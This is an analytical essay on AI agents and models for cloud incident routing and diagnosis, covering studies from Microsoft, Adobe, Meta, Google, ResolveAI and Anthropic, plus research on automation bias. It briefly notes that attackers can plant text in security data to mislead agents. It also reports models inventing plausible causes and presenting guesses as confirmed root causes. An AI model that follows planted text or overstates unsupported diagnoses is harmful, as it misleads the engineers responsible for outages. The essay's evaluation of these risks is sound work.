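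One agent first rewrites the incident report in the vocabulary of these documents and identifies the failure's location, its symptoms and the skills needed to repair it. A second agent shortlists teams using similar past incidents and the teams' documents. The shortlisted teams' agents then search their own logs, share summaries of what they found and vote. A team that gets more than half the votes receives the incident. Otherwise, the system removes the shortlisted teams and uses the new evidence to draw up another list, for up to five rounds. If no team has won a majority by then, the system uses the last vote, and engineers may step in.

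Yu and colleagues built Triangle's knowledge base from 12 months of resolved incidents and tested the system on incidents from the next three months. The strongest older method was a model by Chen and colleagues that updates its answer as engineers discuss an incident. Triangle's accuracy was 54.7% with one assignment and 91.7% with up to five, compared with 43.4% and 67.6% for the older model. The older model had access to the engineers' real discussions, while Triangle gathered its own evidence.

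How impressive the 91.7% figure is depends on what counts as an assignment. Yu and colleagues describe a procedure in which a new round begins when the agents fail to agree, and this doesn't interrupt any engineers. But if an assignment means that a real team received the incident and rejected it, Triangle could send an incident to four wrong teams and still be counted as correct.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy after five rounds fell from 91.7% to 65.8% without the log searches, to 70.4% without the vote, and to 86.1% without the rewriting. The log searches therefore contributed at least as much as the negotiation between agents.

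Microsoft also uses Triangle in production, and Yu and colleagues compared the three months before and after its introduction at six services. Accuracy here means that the team Triangle first chose eventually resolved the incident. Time to engage is the time from the report until the right team has the incident.

| Service | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 82% | 96% | 64% | 96% | 97% |
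| Reduction in time to engage | 18% | 91% | 48% | 72% | 61% | 67% |

The paper's claims of "up to 97%" accuracy and a 91% reduction in time come from the best service on each measure. The simple averages are about 88% and 60%, which are still good. But service D had the lowest accuracy and the second-largest time saving, so something besides correct routing must affect the time. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of routing. Yu and colleagues don't report how often engineers at these services had chosen the right team before.

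Service D scored low because its monitor-generated reports followed a template and contained too little information. A template made routing easy in Microsoft's generative-AI services, but templates help only if they include the information needed for routing.

Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a more modest version, which had been running since mid-2024 and covered six teams by January 2025. A single agent accepts or rejects each incident in its team's queue. An engineer reviews each accepted incident along with the agent's reasons. The agent can return a rejected incident, transfer it or leave it for an engineer.

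Microsoft reports 90% accuracy for these agents, which may be little better than accepting every report. At the median service in the older 20-service study, engineers reassigned about 10.5% of reports, so an agent that accepted everything would have been right about 89.5% of the time. The six teams may have had more misrouted incidents than that, in which case 90% would be a real achievement. The 38% fall in one team's time to mitigate is more persuasive, although Microsoft gives this figure for only that team.

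### Finding the fault

Adobe's system goes beyond routing and tries to diagnose the problem. It uses three agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One searches the logs and follows a customer's session through the services it touched. Another plans the investigation, consults runbooks and recent code changes, and runs diagnostic tools. The third checks whether the findings cover all the affected services, whether the logs support the proposed cause, and whether the recommended fix is practical. This agent can send the work back up to five times. If doubts remain, the system returns its best hypothesis, marked as uncertain.

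Adobe's support analysts watch alerts for all services and pass difficult alerts to engineers, who know their own services well. Bharadwaj and Tu recorded 250 alerts over twelve weeks and compared them with 250 similar alerts that people had handled earlier.

| | Engineers | Support analysts | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a usable diagnosis | 18.4 min | 33.2 min | 2.3 min |
| Named the component at fault correctly | 82.4% | 55.6% | 88.4% |
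| Produced a first report within five minutes | 65.2% | 48.4% | 90.4% |

The agents were eight times as fast as the engineers, a difference unlikely to be chance. The 6-point lead in accuracy could be chance, with only 250 alerts on each side. The accuracy figures may also be biased, because Adobe determined the true cause in a review after each incident, and reviewers who had seen the agents' diagnosis may have been inclined to agree with it. The lead over support analysts is much larger and matters more to the argument, because a company short of engineers is likely to rely on people who don't know each service well.

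For the alert that fired 72 times, the average time to a diagnosis fell from 13.3 minutes to 1.8, saving about 14 hours over the twelve weeks. A person still had to correct and republish the content. The study shows that agents can diagnose quickly, but it doesn't test them on large numbers of alerts at once, since 250 alerts in twelve weeks is only about three a day. At busy times, limits on log searches slowed the system down, and in rare cases it got no logs.

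*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compares a team of agents with one agent that has the same tools, which neither Microsoft's study nor Adobe's does. It tests them on security alerts, such as two logins to one account from places too far apart to travel between in the time. In the team, one agent chooses the relevant checks, several specialised agents gather evidence and another makes the decision. The system escalates the alert if any check indicates a real threat.

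CORTEX achieved an F1 of 0.78 on actionable alerts, those that an analyst should pursue, compared with 0.66 for a single tool-using agent. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX processed nearly six times as much text, and its median time per alert was 152.4 seconds instead of 44.6, which is still within the researchers' three-minute target.

A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates, but Wei and colleagues write that they computed theirs on alerts the system had judged non-actionable. Taken literally, their 14.2% would be the share of dismissed alerts that were real threats, which is much more worrying for a system that closes alerts by itself. Recall would resolve the ambiguity, but their main results do not include it. Security alerts also differ from ordinary ones because an attacker can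 plant text in the data to mislead the agent, a weakness that Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

### Answering the page

In November 2026, ResolveAI introduced SRE-1, a model trained to find the causes of production alerts, and Primary On-call, an agent that takes pages that would otherwise go to an engineer. This account comes from the company's own press release, carried by Business News This Week.

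ResolveAI tested SRE-1 on 49 difficult live cases, running each five times. Training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%, or from 17 to 95 of the 245 runs. During training, the model's tools returned only data from before the alert fired, so it could not look up what engineers found later. ResolveAI doesn't say whether it kept the 49 cases out of training. With so few cases, the true rate could be more than 10 points higher or lower.

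A single investigation therefore fails on about three in five hard cases. ResolveAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the rate does not apply to ordinary pages. Still, the safety of using an agent as a first responder depends on whether it can tell which cases it has failed to solve. Suppose 20 of 100 pages are as hard as these, and the agent gets about 12 of them wrong. If it passes all 12 to an engineer and reports that it has no answer, the company loses a few minutes on each. A confident wrong diagnosis could send the engineer in the wrong direction, and if the agent closes the page, no engineer investigates it.

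ResolveAI's answer is to run several investigations. It says that five SRE-1 runs together match the strongest general model it tested, at lower cost, but it doesn't give their combined pass rate. If every run had an independent 38.8% chance of success, at least one of five would be right 91% of the time, but a majority would be right only 30% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how well the system picks out the correct answer. Real runs are also not independent, since they often fail on the same cases.

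The company claims much higher rates for everyday use, with Primary On-call handling up to 80% of pages without an engineer and correctly identifying up to 95% of root causes. These "up to" figures probably come from the customer with the best results. Salesforce gives a more specific figure, saying that the agent closed more than 70% of one team's pages in the first few weeks of a trial.

ResolveAI recommends starting in shadow mode, in which the agent records what it would have done while engineers handle the pages. The agent then takes over only the kinds of alert it did well on. This is probably the strongest part of the company's case, because a team can compare the agent's answers with its own on the alerts it knows best. ResolveAI also keeps the paging system's timeouts as a backstop. A timeout can bring in an engineer when the agent fails to respond, but it is unlikely to help when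 the agent has wrongly closed the page.

Larger companies are now selling similar products. AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026. Its successor, AWS Ops Agent, followed at the company's re:Invent conference in December, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Ops Agent reviews changes before they reach production and helps investigate and resolve problems.

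At the same conference, NeuBird launched Incident Command, in which an agent runs the response and calls in people for decisions that require human judgment. Delta Air Lines described a more cautious approach, in which people supervise its agents and a switch can cut off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. In a public preview, New Relic's agent can now exchange evidence with AWS DevOps Agent during investigations. These launches show that vendors expect customers to accept agents as first responders, but neither MarketBeat nor Stevens reports test results that would show how well the new products work.

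### Whether the explanation rests on evidence

Critics worry that a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it has found the cause. People usually sound unsure when they have run out of ideas, but a model may still offer a plausible explanation.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found in October and November 2026 that some guessed most of the time, while others seldom did.

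These results do not carry over directly to alerts, because the questions test general knowledge and an agent that can query telemetry has less need to guess. But an agent whose log search returns nothing, as occasionally happened at Adobe, is in a similar position. A company choosing a model for this work should test both how often it finds the cause and what it does when evidence is missing.

Supporters reply that an agent can cite the queries it ran. If it attributes errors to a new release, it can attach the search showing that they began two minutes afterward, and an engineer can repeat the search in seconds. ResolveAI (2026) lets engineers open and change the query behind a finding. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* likewise calls for its agents to be consistently transparent about what data they evaluate and how.

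Citations make invented evidence easy to catch, but they are less useful against a bad inference from real evidence. An agent may attribute errors to a release just because they followed it, or leave out a query that pointed to another cause. A second agent can look for such mistakes, as Adobe's does, but it may miss the same ones the first agent did.

The reply also depends on somebody reading the citations. A team that receives an incident from an agent has a reason to check the evidence and can object, but when an agent closes an alert, there may be no reader. At Adobe's average, closing an alert correctly saves an engineer about 18 minutes. If a wrongly closed alert creates ten hours of extra work, the agent saves time overall only if fewer than about 3% of its closures are wrong. If the extra work is 100 hours, the limit is 0.3%. Adobe's agents named the wrong component in 11.6% of cases.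 Some of those mistakes would have been harmless, but it is much easier to justify letting an agent with that error rate forward alerts than close them.

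## The case for models that advise while engineers decide

A model that only makes suggestions can be wrong quite often and still save time, as long as engineers can check its suggestions quickly, whereas an agent that closes alerts by itself must almost never be wrong. This is the main argument for letting models narrow the search while engineers make the decisions.

Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that looks for the causes of incidents in the company's shared web code. Simple rules select candidate causes, and a language model ranks them. In tests on past investigations, given what engineers knew when each investigation opened, the system identified the cause 42% of the time.

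A program that automatically undid whichever change this model blamed would be wrong more often than right, but the same model could save engineers a lot of time as an adviser. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to find a cause unaided and 5 minutes to check a suggestion. Since 58% of the suggestions are wrong, checking the suggestion first takes 5 + 0.58 × 60 minutes on average, or about 40. At these speeds, advice saves time if more than one suggestion in twelve is right. The calculation assumes that engineers notice when a suggestion is wrong, and experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt that.

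Engineers also have information that a model lacks. At Microsoft, Gao and colleagues found that on-call engineers sometimes already knew which code change had caused an incident, although nothing in the model's data pointed to it. A capacity planner may also know about an upcoming marketing campaign. Spending a day reviewing a forecast adds little delay when the hardware takes months to arrive.

### A list of five teams

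DeepTriage, which Azure has used since October 2017, was an early production system of this kind. An engineer who wants to transfer an incident clicks a button and sees up to five suggested teams. Pham and colleagues built the system from 16 models with different strengths:

- Ten models made of decision trees use the report's text and details such as its severity and data centre. Each learned from a different sample of incidents.
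- Three more tree-based models learned only from incidents that customers reported, which have less structure than a monitor's reports.
- A word index compares the report with the words typical of each team. It needs few examples, so it helps with new teams.
- A similarity search finds past incidents that resemble the new one and the teams that resolved them.
- A neural network combines the text with the other details.

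For each team, DeepTriage keeps the highest confidence score from any of its 16 models and lists the five teams with the highest scores. One confident model can therefore put a team on the list even if the other 15 disagree. This makes the list more likely to include the right team but makes the first choice less reliable. An engineer can skip a wrong first suggestion, whereas an automatic router would act on it.

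Pham and colleagues trained DeepTriage on six months of incidents and tested it on another three days, too short a period to show how it performs after later changes. Its F1 score was 82.9% overall, ranging from about 71% for serious customer-reported incidents in Azure's core services to about 91% for all serious incidents in those services.

The 82.9% is probably based on whether the right team appeared anywhere on the list of five. Only one of the five can be right, so under the usual definition the whole list could not have a precision above 20% or an F1 above 33%. Pham and colleagues must therefore have scored either the first choice alone or whether the list included the right team. They call the first choice's performance modest, so they more likely scored the list, and the figure should not be compared with the accuracy of a system that must pick one team.

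DeepTriage scored lower on incidents that had passed through several teams, with an F1 of 74.1%. If many virtual machines lose their connections, for example, the cause could be a failed network device, a power cut or a limit on usage. Engineers often find the cause by running checks on separate systems, and DeepTriage never receives the results, so the engineers' extra information matters most for these incidents.

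Some teams have automated routing by combining DeepTriage with their own rules. The rules route the incidents they cover, and the rest follow DeepTriage's top suggestion. Accuracy exceeded 90%, which Pham and colleagues credit to the high precision of the rules. DeepTriage is evidence that advice works, but its designers see advice as a stage on the way to full automation.

### Advice that changes with the discussion

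DeepCT is the model by Chen and colleagues that updates its answer as engineers discuss an incident. It starts with the report's title and summary and details such as which monitor raised the incident. It then maintains a running numerical summary of the discussion. When item $t$ arrives, the model combines the old summary $H_{t-1}$ with a new candidate summary $\tilde{H}_t$:

$$H_t = z_t H_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\tilde{H}_t$$

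The values in $z_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old summary to keep. The model learns from past incidents how to calculate them. Discussions contain irrelevant remarks, so DeepCT compares each stage of the summary with the original report and gives less weight to stages that have little to do with it.

Chen and colleagues also changed how they trained the model, because a correct answer is worth more when it comes early. Ordinary training would penalise the model only for its answer at the end of the discussion. DeepCT's training adds up the penalties after every item. For an incident with $l$ items, the total is

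$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{j=1}^{l} \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives the right team after item $j$. Suppose the probabilities after three items are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A penalty on the final answer alone would be only 0.11, leaving little to improve. The full sum is 2.41, most of it from the poor first answer, so training pushes the model to do better early on.

Chen and colleagues trained DeepCT on four months of incidents from 14 Microsoft services and tested it on the next two months. The table compares its accuracy with that of an older neural network trained in two ways.

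| | After one discussion item | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Older network, trained without discussions | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| Older network, trained on whole discussions | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| DeepCT | 64.1% | 72.9% |

DeepCT's lead over the network trained on whole discussions is largest after one discussion item, as its designers intended. But even after five items, it only matches the engineers, whose first assignments were right 72.7% of the time on average across the eight services that Chen and colleagues studied. This comparison is rough because the services differ. DeepCT also gets much of its information from the engineers' discussion, so it would lose accuracy if it replaced them.

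### One model for each team

Each of Microsoft's Scouts predicts only whether one team is responsible for an incident, whereas DeepTriage and DeepCT choose among thousands of teams. A team's engineers know which telemetry matters for their systems, and when those systems change, only that team's model needs to change. Teams can also adopt Scouts one at a time. Gao and colleagues built the first for Azure's physical-network team, which was often suspected in incidents that other teams had caused.

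The network team's Scout works as follows:

1. **Apply exclusions.** The team can list incidents that are never its responsibility, such as those involving a switch it has handed over to another team.
2. **Find components.** The Scout searches the report for the names of servers, switches and clusters. Machines generate most of these names, so simple text patterns can find them.
3. **Abstain if there are none.** Without a named component, the Scout doesn't know which telemetry to examine, so it leaves the incident to the existing routing process.
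4. **Choose a method.** A separate model, the selector, checks important words in the report and how often they appear, and judges whether the incident is familiar or new.
5. **Collect telemetry.** The Scout retrieves the previous two hours of data about the named components, from sources such as connection tests, device reboots and error counts. It reduces each measurement to a few statistics, including the average, the extremes and several percentiles.
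6. **Answer.** For a familiar incident, the Scout uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. For a new one, it uses change-point detection. It returns a yes or no with a confidence score and an explanation.

Change-point detection identifies when a measurement moved from one stable pattern to another, such as packet loss rising from almost nothing to a steady 5%. It needs no past examples of the same fault. If the report names only a few devices, the Scout treats any such change or error as a sign that the network team is responsible. In a whole cluster, harmless changes are common, so another random forest is used to predict whether a failure is likely from the number of changes.

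In one incident, virtual machines kept crashing because they could not reach their storage. The storage team's monitors raised the incident, so its engineers investigated first. They suspected the network and passed the incident to the network team, which found that a configuration change had made a switch reboot. The Scout correctly identified this as a network incident from the reboot count and the connection tests. It answered in under two minutes on average, so it could have spared the storage engineers their investigation.

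### How accurate the Scout was

Gao and colleagues randomly split nine months of incidents into training and test sets. They compared the Scout with Azure's existing process, in which engineers used written instructions, experience and a recommendation model whose only input was the report's text.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 97.5% | 97.7% | 0.98 |
| Existing routing | 87.2% | 91.9% | 0.89 |

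Of 1,000 incidents that belonged to the network team, the Scout would miss 23 and the existing process 81. Of 1,000 incidents that each assigned to the team, the Scout would be wrong about 25 and the existing process about 128. The text-only recommendation model alone had 96.5% precision and 91.3% recall, so the Scout's main advantage over it was finding more of the network team's incidents.

The test favoured the Scout. It used a random split, which usually inflates a model's scores because the model can train on incidents from the same weeks as those in the test. Gao and colleagues also left out incidents with no named component, on which the Scout abstains, so the scores apply only to incidents it can attempt.

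They also ran a harder test, in which the Scout trained on earlier incidents and classified later ones. Retraining every 10 days on all past incidents kept its F1 above 0.9. In October and November, a new type of incident kept recurring, and the Scout consistently misclassified it at first. Versions that were retrained often soon learned to recognise it, while those retrained less often kept making the same mistake. With retraining every 60 days, a new type of incident that appeared just after an update could cause errors for two months.

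The selector reduced this problem somewhat. When retraining was infrequent, a selector that more readily treated incidents as new performed better, because it sent more of them to change-point detection. In general, though, change-point detection was less accurate than the random forest (F1 of 0.94 versus 0.97).

Other mistakes came from missing or misleading data. If a problem had already passed, the telemetry looked healthy. If a report named many clusters, data from healthy devices could hide one faulty switch. If a network fault happened in the same cluster as a load-balancer fault, the Scout could attribute both to the network. Customers' reports often left out necessary information, so Gao and colleagues found it best to run the Scout on them after two teams had investigated. By then the reports contained more evidence, and the Scout could still save time.

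### What went wrong in production

Microsoft used Scout in production only to make suggestions, so engineers could overrule it when it was wrong. Gao and colleagues describe several problems that appeared in production.

Each suggestion included a confidence score and a recommendation to ignore answers below 0.8. Engineers didn't read the recommendation and complained about wrong answers with a confidence of around 0.5. Engineers have little time to read warnings during an incident. Low-confidence answers can account for most of the mistakes they see. Suppose 10% of answers have a confidence of 0.5 and are wrong half the time, while the other 90% are wrong 2% of the time. Per 100 answers, the low-confidence ones produce 5 mistakes and the rest 1.8, so nearly three-quarters of the mistakes come from answers that engineers should have ignored. A system could avoid this by hiding low-confidence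 answers instead of displaying a warning.

The Scout also sometimes got the cause wrong when it was clear from the report or the engineer already knew it. A few such mistakes made engineers reluctant to rely on it, despite its high overall accuracy. They can spot a wrong answer immediately only when they already know the right one, so mistakes on easy incidents probably affect their opinion more than successes on hard ones. Most incidents raised by the network team's own monitors were easy in this way, and the Scout had little to add to them, so Microsoft stopped running it on incidents from those monitors.

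Engineers also found it hard to accept an answer without a reason. The first version of the Scout gave only a decision and a confidence score. Later versions listed the components and telemetry they had examined and, for network incidents, the measurements that pointed to the network. An engineer could then notice, for example, that the Scout had checked the wrong switch. However, some inputs that improved the model's predictions made poor explanations. The number of components in a report confused engineers, who don't use it in their own investigations.

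Others have reached similar conclusions about explanations. DeepTriage's designers made it show how many similar incidents the suggested team had mitigated and how many different engineers had done so. Zhao and colleagues recommend in their review that triage systems show engineers the reasons for an assignment and the model's confidence. The newer Azure system described in *Intelligent Triage* bases its decisions on explicit triage rules, which it can show as justification.

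Some of the Scout's training labels were wrong, and retraining reinforced the errors. The incident system recorded the team that closed an incident as the responsible one, even if another team had found the cause and nobody had formally transferred the incident. Suppose the network team found the fault, but the database team closed the incident. If the Scout correctly assigned it to the network team, its prediction would be marked as a mistake. To improve the model, Microsoft gave past mistakes extra weight in retraining, so the next version would learn especially strongly that such incidents do not belong to the network team. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for the true team in the incident's text. DeepTriage had a similar problem, and Microsoft added a field in which engineers can name the responsible team separately from the one that mitigated the incident.

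When a measurement was unavailable, the production Scout substituted that measurement's average from the training data. This let it answer even if a monitoring system had failed. But an average value usually looks normal, so if a network fault also cuts off the monitors that would have detected it, the substitution can hide the fault. When Gao and colleagues removed 30% of the monitoring systems, F1 fell by about 1% if they chose the systems at random and by less than 8% if they removed the most useful ones first. But they retrained the model without the missing data, so the test resembles the planned retirement of a monitoring system more than a sudden failure during an incident.

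The most serious problem was concept drift. During a few weeks of a two-year period, the Scout's accuracy fell to as low as 50%, even though Microsoft retrained it frequently. Retraining can teach a model about a new kind of incident only after engineers have resolved and labelled enough examples. Most incidents in the data did not belong to the network team, so in a typical week a program that always answered that the network team was not responsible would have done better than 50%. Engineers could reject the Scout's suggestions during the weeks of low accuracy. An automatic router with the same accuracy would have sent many incidents to the wrong team.

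### Where language models help and where they mislead

Language models can collect far more evidence than a Scout, which examines only the data sources in its configuration file. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie explains how this works in live incidents. Palcuie is an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and works on keeping Claude available to users. Palcuie now consults Claude before opening the monitoring dashboards, but doesn't think it can replace the on-call engineer.

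Palcuie divides incident response into observing what is happening, working out what it means, deciding what to do and acting. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at observing because it can run many queries at once and read thousands of log lines without getting tired.

On New Year's Eve, for example, one of Anthropic's models began returning more server errors. Claude searched the logs and traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had run for weeks without this problem, so Claude examined the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests, out of roughly 4,000 accounts whose email addresses followed the same pattern. Most of the 4,000 had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have reported a bug to the team responsible for the code and not called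 the account-abuse team that night.

Claude did much worse on a failure that Anthropic's engineers had seen many times. The servers that run Claude save intermediate results from each prompt in the KV cache, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new word. When the cache fails, the servers must suddenly reprocess many prompts. On a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and later both fall. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie says Claude still confuses correlation with cause in other situations.

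That graph fits either a surge in demand that overloaded the servers or a cache failure that caused both the extra work and the errors. An engineer could tell which by checking whether users had sent more prompts or the servers were finding fewer results in the cache. Adding servers might relieve the load but would not repair the cache. Mistaking a cache failure for a surge in demand could also distort capacity planning, since a forecasting model trained on those request counts would treat the repeated work as real demand.

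*CloudIR-Bench*, a test of language models on cloud incident reports, found a similar weakness. The models often described an incident's effects correctly but invented a plausible cause. In one case, a model recognised that file uploads were failing but blamed a general server or database fault, when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Its answer still scored well because the automatic scoring gave credit for words shared with the correct answer. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) attributes most errors to hallucinations and faulty reasoning when the models have little context or outside evidence, so models that can query telemetry may do better.

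Palcuie uses Claude for the parts of the work it does well. When an alert fires, Claude receives the query behind it and breaks the numbers down by region, type of error and time. It can also follow a single request through several systems and build a timeline. When asked what changed just before an incident, Claude tends to present its answer as the root cause, but Palcuie treats it as a list of possibilities. If a suspicious change is easy to undo, engineers undo it and see whether the errors stop, which tests the proposed cause directly and at little risk.

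Claude also drafts post-incident reports. The drafts are mostly readable, but they tend to name one cause when several factors contributed. Claude also doesn't know the history behind past decisions, such as why a team never tested its backup database. Palcuie's team tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure about for a person to check, and doesn't treat the report as final until engineers have resolved every mark. Otherwise, errors could enter the records that later models use as evidence.

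Microsoft's RCACopilot also separates collecting evidence from judging it. Predefined procedures collect diagnostic data, and a language model then predicts the type of cause. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that data collection has run in production for longer than the predictions, so that longer record is not evidence that the predictions are reliable.

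Another team at Anthropic gives Claude a larger role. *Claude on call* describes it as the first responder when the systems that build and test the company's software fail. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a new setting that morning. This doesn't contradict Palcuie's account, because an engineer had asked Claude to investigate and a failed test usually does less immediate harm to users than an outage.

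### Whether advice is too slow

Advice doesn't end an incident until an engineer reads it and acts. Google Cloud argues that this will become a serious limit as AI tools help developers write more code. It expects development to speed up as much as fourfold, and thinks operating costs can stay steady only if AI agents carry out fixes as well as recommend them.

Defenders of advisory models can reply that a model can do much of the work before an engineer is ready. Google's alert system, which cannot change anything in production, searches telemetry, recent changes and similar incidents in about two minutes, and DeepTriage returns a result in less than a second. Palcuie may need five to ten minutes to reach a computer after a page, and by then Claude has often prepared an overview.

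The best evidence that advice from models saves time comes from Google's A/B tests, which compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause. The hypothesis reduced the average time to mitigate by 10%. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident. That figure covers only the incidents that the dashboards support, and the dashboards also let engineers start some fixes, so the larger reduction does not show that evidence is more useful than a hypothesis.

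Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform that automates investigations for more than 300 teams and runs 50,000 analyses a day. Meta says the platform has shortened the average time to resolve incidents by 20–80%. That range is wide, and Meta does not describe a controlled comparison like Google's, so Google's 10% is a safer guide to what advice alone can achieve. Automating the fix could save more time on routine incidents. If an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, a program that applies the right fix after two minutes saves eight minutes, plus any time the engineer would have spent on diagnosis. The disagreement is over how often the program would apply the wrong fix.

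Engineers may also ignore advice. Junior engineers at Microsoft welcomed DeepTriage because they didn't yet know all the teams. Senior engineers were less enthusiastic, and one said they had known where to send the incident as soon as they opened it. But senior engineers used DeepTriage as often as junior ones, because clicking a suggested team was quicker than finding it in the menu, so usage figures exaggerate the model's influence. Ignoring advice does no harm when the engineer is right, so a company should measure how often suggestions change a decision and whether the new decision is better.

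A harder problem for this approach is that advice may weaken the skills engineers need to judge it. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds an error, suggests undoing a change and turns out to be right. Experienced engineers learned to recognise misleading patterns, such as the one caused by a lost cache, by working through many incidents themselves. New engineers who only approve correct suggestions may not get enough practice to spot a wrong one during a serious outage. Palcuie worries about this and has not found a solution.

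## The case for testing engineers and models together

Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines that share mental work, have raised Palcuie's worry about lost skills for over forty years. The field's main idea, which Nolan (2023) explained to operations engineers in *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, is to think about people and computers as one system.

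The school includes David Woods, Mike Rayo and Dane Morey of Ohio State University. John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs apply its ideas to software incidents. The school argues that a company has to test an engineer and a model together, because neither the model's accuracy nor an engineer's approval of every decision shows how well the two will perform as a pair.

### What automation leaves for people

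Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but can only automate the tasks they understand well enough. Operators are left with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

By the time operators have to take over from an automated system, they may no longer be able to. People remember how to run a plant by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

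The same thing can happen to on-call engineers. Suppose five engineers share 100 pages a month, 10 of them hard. Each engineer handles 18 easy pages and 2 hard ones. If an agent takes over 80 of the easy pages, each engineer is left with 2 easy pages and the same 2 hard ones. Half of their pages are now hard, and they have far fewer easy ones to practise on. Uptime Labs, a company that sells incident-response training, raises two further risks (InfoQ, 2026). Engineers join an incident after the AI has done much of the investigation, so they lack context, and they remain responsible for decisions they may no longer have the expertise to make.

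How serious this is depends on how many incidents remain. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience from their normal work. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training.

Asking people to watch the automation doesn't solve the problem. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. And if a company automated decisions because a computer makes them better or faster than people do, people can't check those decisions. A planner who must approve forecasts for thousands of servers can judge only whether the numbers look acceptable.

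Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Google's Autopilot would probably have kept a leaking job alive by raising its memory limit, which helps only if somebody notices that the limit keeps rising. Bainbridge proposed making automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) includes the same problem in its findings from 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Some automated systems compensated for faults in others until the aircraft was in an unusual state, which made it even harder for the crew to recover.

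Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Similarly, an operations team could have engineers handle some pages without its agent, or work through old incidents. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

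Computer advice can make operators perform worse. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, this happened because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, an autopilot hurt performance on a simple control task but improved it in a complex cockpit simulator. Computer help may therefore be most useful when people are busiest.

### How Joint Activity Testing works

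People can also accept a machine's answer without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. A company can't learn from testing the model alone whether its engineers approve nearly everything, which adds little protection, or check everything from scratch, which saves no time.

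Woods, Rayo and Morey developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to measure this. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). For incident triage, it could work as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** The testers collect past incidents that range from routine to very hard, and whose causes they know.
2. **Vary the quality of the AI's answers.** They include incidents on which the model is right, partly right and badly wrong.
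3. **Vary the help.** Engineers work on some incidents alone and on others with the model's advice.
4. **Score the joint result.** The testers record what the engineers decided and how long they took, whatever the model suggested.
5. **Find where performance collapses.** They plot the results against difficulty, and keep the cases with good advice apart from those with bad advice.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the point of collapse brittleness, and the plots Joint Performance Graphs.

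The last step matters because an average can hide severe failures. Suppose a tool's advice shortens 95 incidents by 10 minutes each and lengthens 5 others by 3 hours each. The average incident is half a minute shorter, so the tool looks harmless, but it has added 15 hours in total to five incidents, any of which could be a major outage.

Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply correcting each error that a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and a correction can introduce new ones. They would rather design tools that help people notice when the AI is wrong and recover from it. They acknowledge that their method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated model tests.

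### The nursing experiment

Their largest published test, in *npj Digital Medicine*, involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives many of the details. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases in a remote-monitoring scenario and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good participant would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

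Every case showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the notes

Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall of 100% would mean they could no longer tell the two apart. For example, if they rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases without AI, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 110% decline would reverse the gap, so that they worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

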